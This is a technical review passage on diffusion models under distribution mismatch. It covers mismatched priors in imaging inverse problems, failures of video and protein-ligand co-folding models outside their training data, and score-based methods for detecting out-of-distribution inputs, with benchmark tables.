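| Black holes | DPS | Scattering objects | 8.1 | Jia and colleagues |
| Walnuts, 32 angles | WCRR | Human scans | 0.8 | Denker and colleagues |
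| Walnuts, 32 angles | DiffPIR | Faces | 3.3 | Denker and colleagues |
| Walnuts, 32 angles | DiffPIR | Human scans | 9.5 | Denker and colleagues |
| Walnuts, 128 angles | DPS | Faces | 3.0 | Denker and colleagues |
| Walnuts, 128 angles | PnP-Flow | Faces | 6.5 | Denker and colleagues |

The kind of image seems to matter most. Using a prior trained on one kind of photograph to reconstruct another loses about a decibel when the visible pixels are well spread. On scientific images, the diffusion priors in the table lost between 3 and 10 decibels, although DPS trained on ellipses lost only 2.1 on walnuts from 128 angles. Jia and colleagues suggest that different kinds of scientific images share less local structure than different kinds of photographs do, which would make a prior trained on one kind less useful for another.

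Denker and colleagues' tests on photographs support this reading. They used diffusion priors trained on one collection of human faces to fill in randomly hidden pixels, first on similar faces and then on animals. Accuracy fell by 3.8 to 5.1 decibels for DPS, DiffPIR, RED-diff and PnP-Flow. It also fell by 3.6 decibels for the plug-and-play version of LSR, which was trained on general photographs, so most of the drop probably came from the animal pictures being harder. That leaves only about 0.3 to 1.5 decibels attributable to the mismatch, close to the loss that Jia and colleagues found.

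A detailed prior hurts reconstruction when it describes the wrong objects, but it can still help when it describes the right ones and the instrument is slightly off. Denker and colleagues tested a correct prior with projection angles that were each off by up to 0.7 degrees. With 128 angles, PnP-Flow lost only 1.2 decibels and stayed slightly ahead of LSR.

The solver determines how far good data can correct the prior. Denker and colleagues tested walnut-trained priors with 128 angles, lowering the noise in steps to zero. Total variation improved from 28.5 to 42.6 decibels and PnP-Flow from 33.1 to 45.4, but DPS stayed at about 27. At the lowest nonzero noise level, the squared misfit of DPS rose to 131 times the expected value, so it was failing to use the more accurate data. A solver with this defect can't benefit from informative measurements as the theorem describes, whichever prior it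 has.

The search over starting noise is harder to judge. Denker and colleagues tested DMPlug, an earlier method of the same family, and it failed on tomography even with a prior trained on walnuts. It reached 19.7 decibels with both 16 and 128 projection angles, and at 128 its squared misfit was still more than six times the expected value. The failure must come from the short sampler or the optimisation, since the prior was right and the data were plentiful.

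DMPlug also lost the most in the change from human faces to animals, at 6.6 decibels, about 3 more than the plug-and-play LSR. This conflicts with the small losses that Jia and colleagues report for their version. Their optimiser and stopping rule may explain part of the difference. On animals, DMPlug ended with a squared misfit 1.8 times the expected value, so it may have stopped before fitting the visible pixels. On matched faces, the newer version was 1.0 decibel better than DMPlug, but neither study tested it on the walnuts.

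## Failures on new conditions in physics video and molecular structure

In the reconstructions above, a forward operator links the image to the measurement, and the network supplies only the prior. A conditional diffusion model has to learn the link between condition and output from examples. Its network receives a noisy output x_t and a condition c, such as the opening frames of a video or the chemical structure of a drug, and the ideal denoiser is E[x_0 | x_t, c].

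The condition usually enters the network without noise, so noise doesn't fill gaps among the training conditions. If a set of conditions has zero probability in training, Chen and Xia's replacement argument applies at every noise level, and the training distribution doesn't constrain the output for those conditions. Only experiments can show what a network does there, and they are easiest to interpret when researchers know the correct output.

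### Simulated balls

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained diffusion models on videos of simulated mechanics. In the simplest task, a ball moves at constant speed. The model receives the first three of 32 frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generates the rest. In the second task two balls collide, and in the third a ball falls in an arc. The training videos covered a limited range of speeds and sizes, and the researchers tested the models inside and outside that range.

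Each diffusion network started from random weights, so no earlier training could affect the results. The researchers measured the balls' speed in the generated frames and compared it with the speed in the simulator. The error was 0.010 even on the simulator's own videos. On the constant-speed task, a model with 310 million parameters, trained on three million videos, had an error of 0.012 inside the training range and 0.427 outside it.

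More training videos and larger models didn't reliably reduce errors outside the training range. A model with 90 million parameters had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and three million videos, and one with 456 million parameters did no better than the smaller models. The rules "a ball keeps its speed" and "a ball moves at one of the speeds seen in training" both fit every training video, so adding videos from the same range can't rule out either one.

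Outside their training range, the models tended to imitate training cases. One model, trained only on speeds from 2.5 to 4.0, made slower balls speed up. When Kang and colleagues added mirror images of the training videos, some slow balls reversed direction after the third frame. The researchers interpret this as copying the closest training case. But velocity alone can't determine which case the model copies, because a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5.

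Colour mattered most. In all 1,400 test cases, a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls right after the opening frames. In pairwise comparisons of features, size came next, then velocity, then shape.

The model handled some missing conditions well. When the training speeds were 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, balls at speeds in between drifted toward one of the two ranges, but when the gap was narrower, the model mostly kept their speed. In collisions, it also did well on combinations of speeds in a hole surrounded by training data, but its errors were large beyond the outer edge of the data. All of these conditions lie outside the training support, so that fact alone isn't enough to predict which ones fail.

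Kang and colleagues also tested new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible scene types. They held out ten types for testing, trained the 456-million-parameter model on some of the others, and asked people to count physically implausible videos.

| Scene types in training | Training videos | Implausible, familiar types | Implausible, new types |
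|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600,000 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

Even the six types included every pair of object kinds, so seeing every pair in training wasn't enough. The number of videos grew with the number of types, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data. Model size mattered too, since the 90-million-parameter model trained on all 60 types produced implausible videos in 24 per cent of new scenes.

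These experiments narrow down the cause of the failures but don't isolate a component. The fixed autoencoder that compressed the videos could reproduce them accurately, so it could represent the right answer. The given frames and the noisy video entered the same transformer, so there was no separate conditioning network to test. The remaining explanation is a combination of missing data and the way the transformer extrapolates.

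### Video models since 2024

Diffusion models still failed this kind of test in 2026, when Li, Liu and colleagues repeated it with five tasks in *Learning How the World Evolves*. They compared a diffusion transformer with their own model, LDR, which doesn't use diffusion. LDR turns the three given frames into coordinates and calculates velocity and acceleration by subtraction. Its network predicts only how the acceleration changes. The table gives the average error in the balls' position, which isn't comparable with the speed errors above.

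| Model | Inside the training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion transformer | 0.069 | 0.369 |
| LDR | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| LDR with the diffusion model's autoencoder | 0.062 | 0.151 |
| LDR without the built-in motion equations | 0.104 | 0.273 |

The autoencoder seems to cause only part of the problem, because the error outside the range in the third row stays far below the diffusion model's. LDR's advantage comes largely from its equations. For a ball at constant speed, the network only has to predict zero, so LDR doesn't have to learn from the videos that the speed stays constant. Li, Liu and colleagues trained each model only once and gave the diffusion model at most a fifth of the training steps that Kang and colleagues used.

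Large general-purpose video models are harder to test this way because outsiders rarely know exactly what was in the training data. They still make physical errors. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models scored lower on scenes that combine several physical laws than on scenes with one, and lower on real scenes than on simulated ones. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art models frequently violate physics, and attributes this to flaws in attention, the mechanism that passes information between parts of a video.

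Video diffusion models may already contain some of the information needed to generate physically plausible videos. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that their internal states contain a readable signal of whether a video is physically plausible, even when the models generate videos that break the same physical laws. *LikePhys* (2025) tests models without generating videos. It uses pairs of simulated videos that differ only in whether they obey physics, and checks which one the model assigns a higher likelihood. If a model passed this test but still generated physically impossible videos, the fault would probably be in its sampling.

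### Drugs in protein pockets

Models that predict molecular structure have more clearly separated components. Co-folding models predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a small molecule, or ligand, that binds to it. In AlphaFold 3 and similar models, a large network called the trunk turns the protein's sequence, the ligand's chemical structure and an alignment of related protein sequences into a table of relations between every pair of units. A smaller diffusion module then generates the atoms' coordinates from noise, conditioned on this table.

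AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 2 ångströms of its true position in 80.5 per cent of cases on PoseBusters, a common benchmark, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. But *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) found that 87 per cent of the PoseBusters complexes closely resemble training examples.

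The Runs N' Poses benchmark consists of 2,600 protein-ligand structures released after the models' training cutoff in September 2021. Each complex gets a similarity score from 0 to 100, based on its closest match in the training data. The score is the share of the binding pocket that lines up with the training pocket, multiplied by the overlap between the two ligands' poses in shape and chemical features. A prediction succeeds if the ligand is within 2 ångströms of its true position and the distances between ligand and protein are accurate.

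Success fell steadily as similarity to the training data decreased for all four models tested, AlphaFold 3, Protenix, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models* describes a nearly linear decline to about 20 per cent for the most unfamiliar poses. In *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026) report success rates in the lowest similarity band (scores from 0 to 20) of 28.9 per cent for AlphaFold 3, 27.8 for the newer ESMFold2 and 21.1 for Protenix. These percentages would fit 26, 25 and 19 successes in 90 cases, so the differences between the models could easily be due to chance.

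Isomorphic Labs (2026), which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, reports that its newer system, IsoDDE, is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 in this band. A blog post by Dubach gives the rates as 50 per cent for IsoDDE and roughly 23 per cent for AlphaFold 3. The company's announcement doesn't describe the architecture, so readers can't tell from it which component improved.

Such a gain can be hard to see in an overall average. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page lists 2,073 test complexes, of which 76 are in the lowest band and 1,470 score above 50. Raising success in the lowest band from 23 to 50 per cent would raise the overall rate by only one percentage point.

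### What the benchmark's controls show

Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar complexes are harder by giving a classical docking program the true shape of each protein with its ligand bound. The program did about equally well at all similarity levels, so placing the ligand isn't harder in the unfamiliar complexes once the pocket's shape is right. The test doesn't show whether that shape is equally easy to predict. When the program used AlphaFold 3's predicted proteins instead, its success also fell as similarity decreased.

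Another control copied the ligand's pose from the most similar training complex and adjusted it to fit. For the complexes most similar to the training data, this was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3 when judged only by the ligand's position. AlphaFold 3's success on those complexes is therefore weak evidence that it has learned how molecules bind.

Each model generated 25 structures per complex. Even the best of the 25, picked using the true structure, got worse as similarity to the training data fell, so choosing the wrong prediction wasn't the main problem. Boltz-1x, which adds physical guidance during sampling, removed most overlaps between atoms but showed the same decline.

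The evidence on whether more training data helps is mixed. Many of the successes at low similarity involved ligands with more than 100 close relatives in the training set, which suggests that more examples help. But Boltz-2, which trained on over 25,000 additional structure entries, didn't discernibly improve at a given level of similarity. The extra data mainly moved test complexes into higher similarity bands.

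*Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025) added many synthetic complexes to the training data. On a later subset of Runs N' Poses, at least one of the model's five attempts was accurate and physically valid for 85.2 per cent of complexes, compared with 74.4 per cent for AlphaFold 3. Performance rose with the amount of synthetic data, but Pearl also has a different diffusion module, so the data may not explain the whole gain over AlphaFold 3. If the lowest band makes up as small a share of this subset as of the full benchmark, most of the gain must come from more familiar complexes.

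### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, changed the condition so that the correct answer should change too. They started with the protein CDK2 and its ligand ATP, and replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ligand. One version used glycine, which has almost no side chain, and another used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. A third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

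For the glycine version of the protein, all four models still placed ATP in the same way. For the phenylalanine version, two of the four kept ATP entirely inside the filled pocket, and some predictions had overlapping atoms. Physical simulations gave a probability of 0.61 that ATP binds to the normal protein, 0.42 for the glycine version and zero for the other two. The glycine predictions may therefore be partly right, and the predictions for the other two versions are stronger evidence of failure.

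The simulations also cast doubt on one apparent success. When the researchers added a single methyl group to glucose in another protein, Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket, which they describe as the expected response. In the simulation, however, the modified glucose still had a 0.81 probability of binding.

Masters and colleagues then repeated the three changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. Among high-confidence predictions, 78 per cent placed the ligand within 2 ångströms of its true position before any change, and 42 to 52 per cent still did afterwards. The researchers didn't simulate these complexes, so the number of wrong predictions is uncertain.

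### Trunk or diffusion module

The fault in these tests may start with the input, before either network runs. Masters and colleagues point out that a database search would probably return the same related proteins for the altered sequence, leaving much of the model's input unchanged. This can't be the whole explanation. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* found that AlphaFold 3 depends heavily on alignments of related proteins but Chai-1 and Boltz-1 don't, and both of those models also kept ATP in the third altered pocket.

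Jang and colleagues come closest to testing the trunk separately. They translated the pair tables of several co-folding models into one model's format, averaged them, and passed the result to that model's unchanged diffusion module. For two complexes in which a small molecule holds two proteins together, this produced a correct structure, although a hundred samples from the original models included none. The diffusion module could therefore generate those structures, and the earlier failures came from the condition it was given.

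In the lowest band of Runs N' Poses, the same change raised Protenix's success rate from 21.1 to 25.6 per cent and ESMFold2's from 27.8 to 28.9 per cent. Most of the failures in that band remained, and they could come from either component, because the averaged table may still be wrong.

Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, tested what a linear classifier could read from the internal states of the trunk and the diffusion module. It identified amino acids almost perfectly from the trunk's states, with an F1 score of 1.00 (the maximum), but scored only 0.66 on the diffusion module's. It predicted the protein's local geometry about equally well from both. If the diffusion module largely ignores chemistry, that would explain why changing the amino acids in a pocket has so little effect.

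But the module may use chemical information from the trunk without storing it in a form that a linear classifier can read. Conversely, Jedryszek and colleagues found a direction in the trunk's states that reliably identified strands, a common protein shape, but adding it didn't produce more strands. The readable signal of plausibility inside video models may likewise have no effect on what they generate.

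### Similarity as a measure of support

Similarity to the closest training example is only a rough measure of support. It ignores how many training examples are nearby, although the results for common ligands suggest that this count matters. It can also give different cases the same score, since a score of 45 can mean a 90 per cent match in the pocket and a 50 per cent match in the pose, or the reverse.

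The Runs N' Poses score depends on the ligand's true pose, which the model has to predict, as well as on the condition the model is given. A familiar protein and a familiar ligand can therefore get a low score because they bind in an unusual way. This seems to be common, since the models usually found the right pocket, and even complexes scoring 30 to 40 shared on average more than 60 per cent of their protein sequence with the closest training example.

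Measures based only on the condition can miss this kind of novelty. *SigmaDock* (2025) notes that in AlphaFold 3's own published results, accuracy falls as sequence similarity to the training data rises, which is the opposite of the trend in Runs N' Poses. The altered binding sites are another example, because the correct structure changes even though their sequences stay close to the originals.

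*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested ligands of a single enzyme and found that co-folding can accurately predict poses even for ligands unlike those in the training data. AlphaFold 3 placed the centre of the ligand within 2.5 ångströms of its true position in 92 per cent of 489 structures, compared with 80 per cent for a docking program. These complexes all share one binding site, so the result doesn't show how well the models would do on an unfamiliar one.

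## How mismatch is detected

The similarity scores in the protein benchmark depend on the true structure, which a user of the model doesn't have. A practical detector must rely on the available data. This is sometimes a clean input, such as a photograph or the starting state of a simulation, but in an inverse problem it is only the measurement.

Most research is on clean inputs. Researchers usually pick two image collections, treat one as familiar and the other as unfamiliar, and check how well a detector's score separates them. They report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a more anomalous score than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate the unfamiliar images as more normal.

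### Why likelihood misleads

The obvious way to detect mismatch is to compute the density a model assigns to an input and flag low values. Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) showed in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* that this can fail badly. They tested DenseFlow, a normalizing flow that gives exact likelihoods, on ImageNet photographs and on kinds of images that are rare in ImageNet. The average negative log-likelihood was 3.4 for ordinary photographs, 2.5 for artistic renditions and 1.2 for sketches. Lower values mean higher likelihood, so the model assigned sketches a much higher likelihood than photographs.

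On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, a diffusion model's approximate likelihood correlated poorly with two measures of how many similar images lie near each one.

Likelihood can fail to detect mismatch even when the model is perfect, because a high-dimensional normal distribution has its highest density near the mean, where almost no samples fall. In 3,072 dimensions, halving every value of a typical standard normal sample raises its log-density by about 1,152, so a detector that flags low density would score the halved sample as less anomalous than the original. Sketches, which are mostly blank paper, may get high likelihoods for a similar reason.

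Whether a diffusion model assigns unfamiliar images lower likelihoods than familiar ones depends on the images. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, tested likelihood on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, the AUROC was 0.091, so the model nearly always rated house numbers as more probable. With the roles reversed, it was 0.990. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would therefore detect most of the house numbers in the first case but miss nearly all the CIFAR-10 images in the second.

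### The path from image to noise

Heng and colleagues replaced likelihood with DiffPath, which measures the path an image takes when the deterministic sampler turns it into noise. It works as follows:

1. Encode the image in ten steps and record the network's noise estimate ε at each one. This estimate is the learned score multiplied by −σ_t.
2. Subtract successive estimates to measure how fast ε changes, which indicates how sharply the path bends.
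3. Add up the entries of ε over all pixels and steps, then do the same with their squares and cubes. Repeat this for the changes in ε, which gives six numbers in total.
4. Fit a density to these six numbers on a set of familiar images, and flag a new image if its own six numbers have a low density.

The sums of plain values and cubes matter because they preserve signs. A simpler version that used only the total squared size of the changes could not tell CIFAR-10 photographs from their negatives, with an AUROC of 0.500, while the six-number version reached 0.994.

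DiffPath can use the same network for every pair of datasets, so a new in-distribution dataset requires only a new density fit. A network trained on CelebA portraits separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.910, without training on either. The network does need to be trained on some images, since one with random weights averaged an AUROC of 0.501 over 12 pairs, compared with 0.931 for the network trained on CelebA and 0.850 for one trained on ImageNet.

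The theoretical case for DiffPath is incomplete. Heng and colleagues start from a formula that expresses the KL divergence between two distributions in terms of the difference between their scores. But DiffPath uses only one network, and often evaluates it on images unlike its training data. The formula does not guarantee that one network's score estimates will differ in size between two collections of images.

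### Score and curvature

The shrunken sample in the likelihood example had too high a density for a typical sample. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, use a statistic that catches such cases:

T(x) = ‖∇log p_t(x)‖² / (−Δ log p_t(x)).

The numerator of T is the squared length of the score, and the denominator measures how strongly the log-density curves downward. Integration by parts shows that the two have the same average over p_t, so T should be near 1 for typical samples in high dimensions.

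For the standard normal distribution, T is ‖x‖²/d. With d = 3,072, nearly all samples have a T between 0.92 and 1.08, while the halved sample has a T of about 0.25 and the origin has a T of 0. But T ignores direction in this example. An image with the right length concentrated in a single pixel would have a T of exactly 1, although the distribution would practically never produce such an image.

The denominator requires summing thousands of second derivatives. SCOPED estimates this sum from the network's response along one random direction, which takes about as much computation as another network evaluation. It does this at a low noise level, which preserves fine detail, and at a medium one, which preserves mainly coarse structure. At each level, it compares T with its distribution on familiar images, then keeps the more anomalous of the two results.

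### Posterior covariance

Another signal is how uncertain the clean image remains after the denoiser has seen a noisy version. Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, use the identity

Cov[x_0 | x_t] = σ_t² ∇D(x_t),

where ∇D is the matrix of derivatives of the ideal denoiser. If a small change to the noisy image changes the estimate a lot, the clean image is still very uncertain.

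The full matrix would have more than nine million entries for a small colour image, so EigenScore finds only its largest eigenvalues, the variances in the most uncertain directions:

1. Add noise to the image and choose a few random directions.
2. Move the noisy image slightly forward and backward along each direction, and take the difference between the two denoised estimates.
3. Make the resulting directions perpendicular to one another and repeat, so that they turn toward the most uncertain directions.
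4. Add up the three largest eigenvalues and average over 20 draws of noise.
5. Standardise the result at each noise level by its mean and standard deviation on familiar images, then add the levels together. A high total indicates an unfamiliar image.

The method needs a network trained on the familiar image collection. Shoushtari and colleagues argue that the covariance should grow on unfamiliar images because a denoiser trained for one distribution makes larger errors on another. But a biased estimate can cause the extra error without changing the covariance.

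For example, suppose the training data follow N(0, 1) and σ = 1. The posterior variance is then 0.5 at every noisy point. If the true signal is 8, the estimate averages 4 and its squared error is about 16, but the variance is still 0.5. So although experiments have found a larger covariance on unfamiliar images, the theory doesn't guarantee it.

### Broken symmetries

If a distribution stays the same when every image is mirrored, then mirroring an image also mirrors its score. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a network's score behaves this way. It adds noise to an image, transforms the noisy image, computes the score, undoes the transformation on the score, and compares the result with the score of the untransformed noisy image. It divides the squared difference by the squared size of the original score, then averages over flips, rotations and one-pixel shifts.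 It uses the noise levels at which this average varies least among familiar images.

A network learns approximate symmetries from its training images and its architecture, and these symmetries may fail where it had no examples. GEPC therefore depends on errors in the learned score. In the N(0, 1) example, the exact score is −x/(1 + σ²), so changing the sign of x changes the sign of the score at 8 just as it does at 0. A perfect network would pass the sign-change test everywhere, so GEPC would not detect the unusual input.

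Rouzoumka and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average symmetry violation for unfamiliar data, but the bound can fall to zero when the asymmetries in the data and in the network's error cancel out. They also note that the method may work poorly on data without the chosen symmetries.

GEPC has the advantage of showing where in an image the symmetry fails. On radar images of the sea, the violations were concentrated on ships and their wakes, even though the network had been trained on ordinary photographs.

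### Benchmark results

The table gives AUROCs for selected pairs, with the familiar collection named first. The last column gives the average AUROC over the nine pairs common to all five methods. EigenScore and likelihood use a separate network for each familiar collection, while the other three use one network trained on portraits.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, portraits | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | Average of nine |
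|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.521 | 0.990 | 0.652 |
| DiffPath | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.590 | 0.939 | 0.918 |
| SCOPED | 0.814 | 0.940 | 0.477 | 0.971 | 0.892 |
| EigenScore, fixed settings | 0.778 | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.990 | 0.919 |
| GEPC | 0.842 | 0.999 | 0.554 | 0.880 | 0.908 |

Most of the detectors fail on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs much like those in CIFAR-10 but of different kinds of objects. SCOPED does slightly worse than guessing. EigenScore does much better, but its AUROC drops to 0.635 when CIFAR-100 is the familiar collection and CIFAR-10 is the unfamiliar one. SVHN is also difficult for SCOPED, EigenScore and GEPC when CIFAR-10 is the familiar collection.

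EigenScore's published average AUROC of 0.869 covers 12 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image collections, including three with CIFAR-100 as the familiar one. Shoushtari and colleagues chose the noise levels for each pair using images from the unfamiliar collection, which a real user wouldn't have. With one fixed setting for all pairs, the average was 0.834, and the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against portraits was only 0.448.

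The newer methods don't clearly improve on MSMA, a simpler method from 2020. MSMA uses the size of the score at ten noise levels and averaged 0.928 on the same nine pairs. According to Heng and colleagues, MSMA needs a separate network for each familiar collection, so DiffPath's main advantage is that it can reuse one network.

Small differences in setup can change the results more than the choice of detector. Heng and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.979 for DiffPath on SVHN against portraits, but Shoushtari and colleagues got 0.328 when they ran it. Resizing can also inflate a detector's score. When Heng and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images but shrank portraits to the same size, DiffPath with an ImageNet network separated them with an AUROC of 0.999. Once both collections were equally blurred, the AUROC fell to 0.502, so the detector had been relying on blur.

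More varied training data doesn't always improve detection. Barkley and colleagues tested SCOPED on data from three simulated robots. For two of them, networks trained on the most varied data were consistently worse at detecting a change in how the robot was controlled.

### Scoring a prediction together with its input

An unfamiliar input matters mainly if it leads to a wrong prediction. Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler (2026), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, therefore include the prediction in the score. Their method works with any regression network that predicts an output y from an input x:

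1. Train a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, without involving the regression network.
2. For a new input x, compute the regression network's prediction ŷ.
3. Use the diffusion model to compute the joint log-likelihood log p(x, ŷ).
4. Flag the prediction if this value is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a small set of training examples.

For step 3, write z for the pair (x, ŷ). The probability flow equation carries z to noise, and the log-likelihood is

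log p_0(z_0) = log p_T(z_T) − ½ ∫ ∇·s_θ(z_t, t) dσ_t².

The divergence ∇·s_θ adds up how fast each component of the score changes along its own coordinate, and the integral corrects for how the flow stretches or squeezes volume.

The joint log-likelihood equals log p(x) + log p(ŷ | x), so it falls when either the input is unusual or the prediction doesn't fit the input. For example, if two coordinates have standard normal distributions with a correlation of 0.9, and a network predicts the second from the first, the best prediction for an input of 2 is 1.8. If the network predicts −1.8 instead, the joint log-likelihood falls by 34, while the likelihood of the input alone stays the same.

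Raonic and colleagues found a similar difference in fluid simulations. The likelihood of the input alone had no clear relation to the prediction error, and one set of flows had the highest likelihoods but large errors. When they used the likelihood of the input and prediction together, errors rose clearly as the likelihood fell.

The AUROCs below measure how well the joint likelihood separates predictions with large errors from those with small ones. An error counts as large if it exceeds 95 per cent of the errors on a sample of training data.

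| Task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Wave equation | 0.936 |
| Fluid flow, one training set | 0.999 |
| Fluid flow, mixed training sets | 0.992 |
| Humidity forecasts | 0.992 |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.808 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from including the prediction rather than from using likelihood. When Raonic and colleagues applied a DiffPath-style statistic to the same pairs, it averaged 0.927 over the five tasks, compared with 0.945 for joint likelihood. Both methods did worst on the brain scans, which included a different scan type, a different viewing direction and less aggressive tumours than the training set.

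The likelihood alone isn't enough to estimate how large an error will be, so Raonic and colleagues fitted a curve to about 64 test examples with known answers. Without such examples, the method can only sort predictions into likely good and likely bad.

The joint likelihood can also miss a change in the relation between input and output. Suppose the correlation in the example changes from 0.9 to −0.9 at a new site. For an input of 2, the network still predicts 1.8, although the true output is now around −1.8. The joint likelihood is as high as before because it doesn't use the true output.

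### Estimating a shift from measurements alone

In an inverse problem, there is no clean input to score. Shoushtari, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Detection of Distribution Shift in Inverse Problems using Diffusion Models*, instead estimate the distance between two image distributions from a set of incomplete measurements. Let p be the distribution of the true images and q the distribution behind the prior. With clean images from p, one could use

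KL(p‖q) = ½ ∫ E_{x_t∼p_t} ‖∇log p_t(x_t) − ∇log q_t(x_t)‖² dσ_t².

For inpainting, let P be a mask that keeps some pixels and sets the rest to zero. Their theorem for noiseless measurements replaces each noised image with its masked version:

KL(p‖q) = ½ ∫ E ‖W(∇log p_t(Px_t) − ∇log q_t(Px_t))‖² dσ_t², with W = E[P]^(−3/2).

The expectation also averages over masks, and W gives more weight to pixels that are rarely visible. The theorem makes two assumptions:

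- The measurements together cover every direction in which images can vary. For inpainting, every pixel must be visible under some mask.
- All the forward operators become simple masks in the same coordinate system. This holds for inpainting, where the coordinates are pixels, and for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), where they are spatial frequencies.

The formula can't be exact as stated. If p and q are Gaussians that differ only in their means, the difference between their scores is the same at every point, so masking doesn't change it and the weights only inflate the result. When each pixel is visible half the time, the formula gives eight times the true KL divergence. Masked images are also unlike anything the two networks were trained on, so the estimate relies on extrapolated scores.

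The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental. Shoushtari and colleagues compared a diffusion model of human faces with models of faces in artworks, animal faces and microscope images. Mismatch estimates from masked images of faces were close to those from clean images, and the ranking of the three alternatives was the same. In one test with only 20 measurements, the estimate was 2.10, compared with 1.97 from clean images, and adding strong noise barely changed it. Comparing brain scans with knee and prostate scans gave similar results.

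The estimate is hard to use in practice because it needs the scores of both distributions. Someone who suspects that a prior is wrong usually has no diffusion model of the true images, and if they had one, they could use it as the prior. The method is more useful for comparing existing models, for example to see which is closest to a model of the images at hand.

The formula also suggests a way to improve a mismatched prior: make its score agree better with that of the true images at the masked points. Shoushtari and colleagues fine-tuned the animal-face model on masked measurements of human faces, then used it with DPS to fill in masked faces:

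| Prior | PSNR in decibels |
|---|---|
| Animal faces | 25.84 |
| Animal faces, aligned with 64 measurements | 26.14 |
| Animal faces, aligned with 128 measurements | 26.52 |
| Human faces | 28.36 |

Alignment with 128 measurements closed about a quarter of the gap to the matched prior. In an easier version of the task, with less missing data and no noise, it closed only about a tenth.

### Model evidence for a single measurement

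With just one measurement y, a natural test is the model evidence p(y), the probability density that the prior and the forward operator together give to y. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule and averaging over the posterior gives

log p(y) = E_{x∼p(x|y)}[log p(y | x)] − KL(p(x | y)‖p(x)).

The first term measures how well the reconstruction fits the measurement, and the second measures how far the prior had to shift to achieve that fit.

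In the one-dimensional example, the prior is N(0, 1), the noise variance is 0.04 and the reading is 8. The fit term is −1.0 and the KL divergence is 30.7, so the log-evidence is −31.7, compared with −1.4 for a reading of 1. A data-consistency check would hardly distinguish the two readings, because the reconstruction of 7.7 is only 1.5 noise standard deviations from 8.

Computing the evidence directly would require an average over every signal the prior allows. The estimator DiME (2026) instead integrates over the noise levels that a diffusion posterior sampler passes through. To see why this can work, note that the scores of the noised posterior and the noised prior differ exactly by the measurement term. The KL divergence between posterior and prior is therefore

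½ ∫ E_{x_t∼p_t(x_t|y)} ‖∇log p_t(y | x_t)‖² dσ_t².

A posterior sampler already approximates this measurement term at every step, so its intermediate samples contain the information needed for the integral.

Errors in the measurement term matter more here than in ordinary sampling because the integral squares that term. In the earlier example, DPS pulled 21 times too strongly toward the measurement, so the squared term would be 441 times too large. Estimating the evidence therefore requires a more accurate posterior sampler.

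Evidence also shares a weakness of likelihood, since an unusually bland measurement can have a very high density. One remedy is to simulate many measurements from the prior and check whether the real one's evidence is unusually high or low compared with theirs. Another is to compare several priors on the same measurement. For the reading of 8, the evidence is about 2 × 10¹³ times higher under the prior N(8, 1) than under N(0, 1). This comparison shows which prior fits better, but both could be wrong.

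### Testing a proposed discrepancy on M87*

Wang and Bouman use PIVOT (2026) to find out which assumption in a prior is wrong by inferring how strongly a proposed discrepancy is present.

The underlying idea is to let the prior vary with a strength λ, where λ = 0 is the original prior, and to apply Bayes' rule to λ:

p(λ | y) ∝ p(y | λ) p(λ).

Suppose the prior's mean is off by λ, and every λ is equally plausible beforehand. For the reading of 8, the posterior for λ is then N(8, 1.04). Zero is almost eight standard deviations from the posterior mean, which is strong evidence for a shift. If the shift were confined to the null space, the posterior for λ would equal its prior.

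On measurements of the black hole M87*, PIVOT gave consistent signs of extra compact emission, meaning more light concentrated in a small area than the original prior would suggest. The evidence on ellipticity (how elongated the source is) was inconclusive. The source could still be elongated, because the measurements may contain too little information about its shape to show it.

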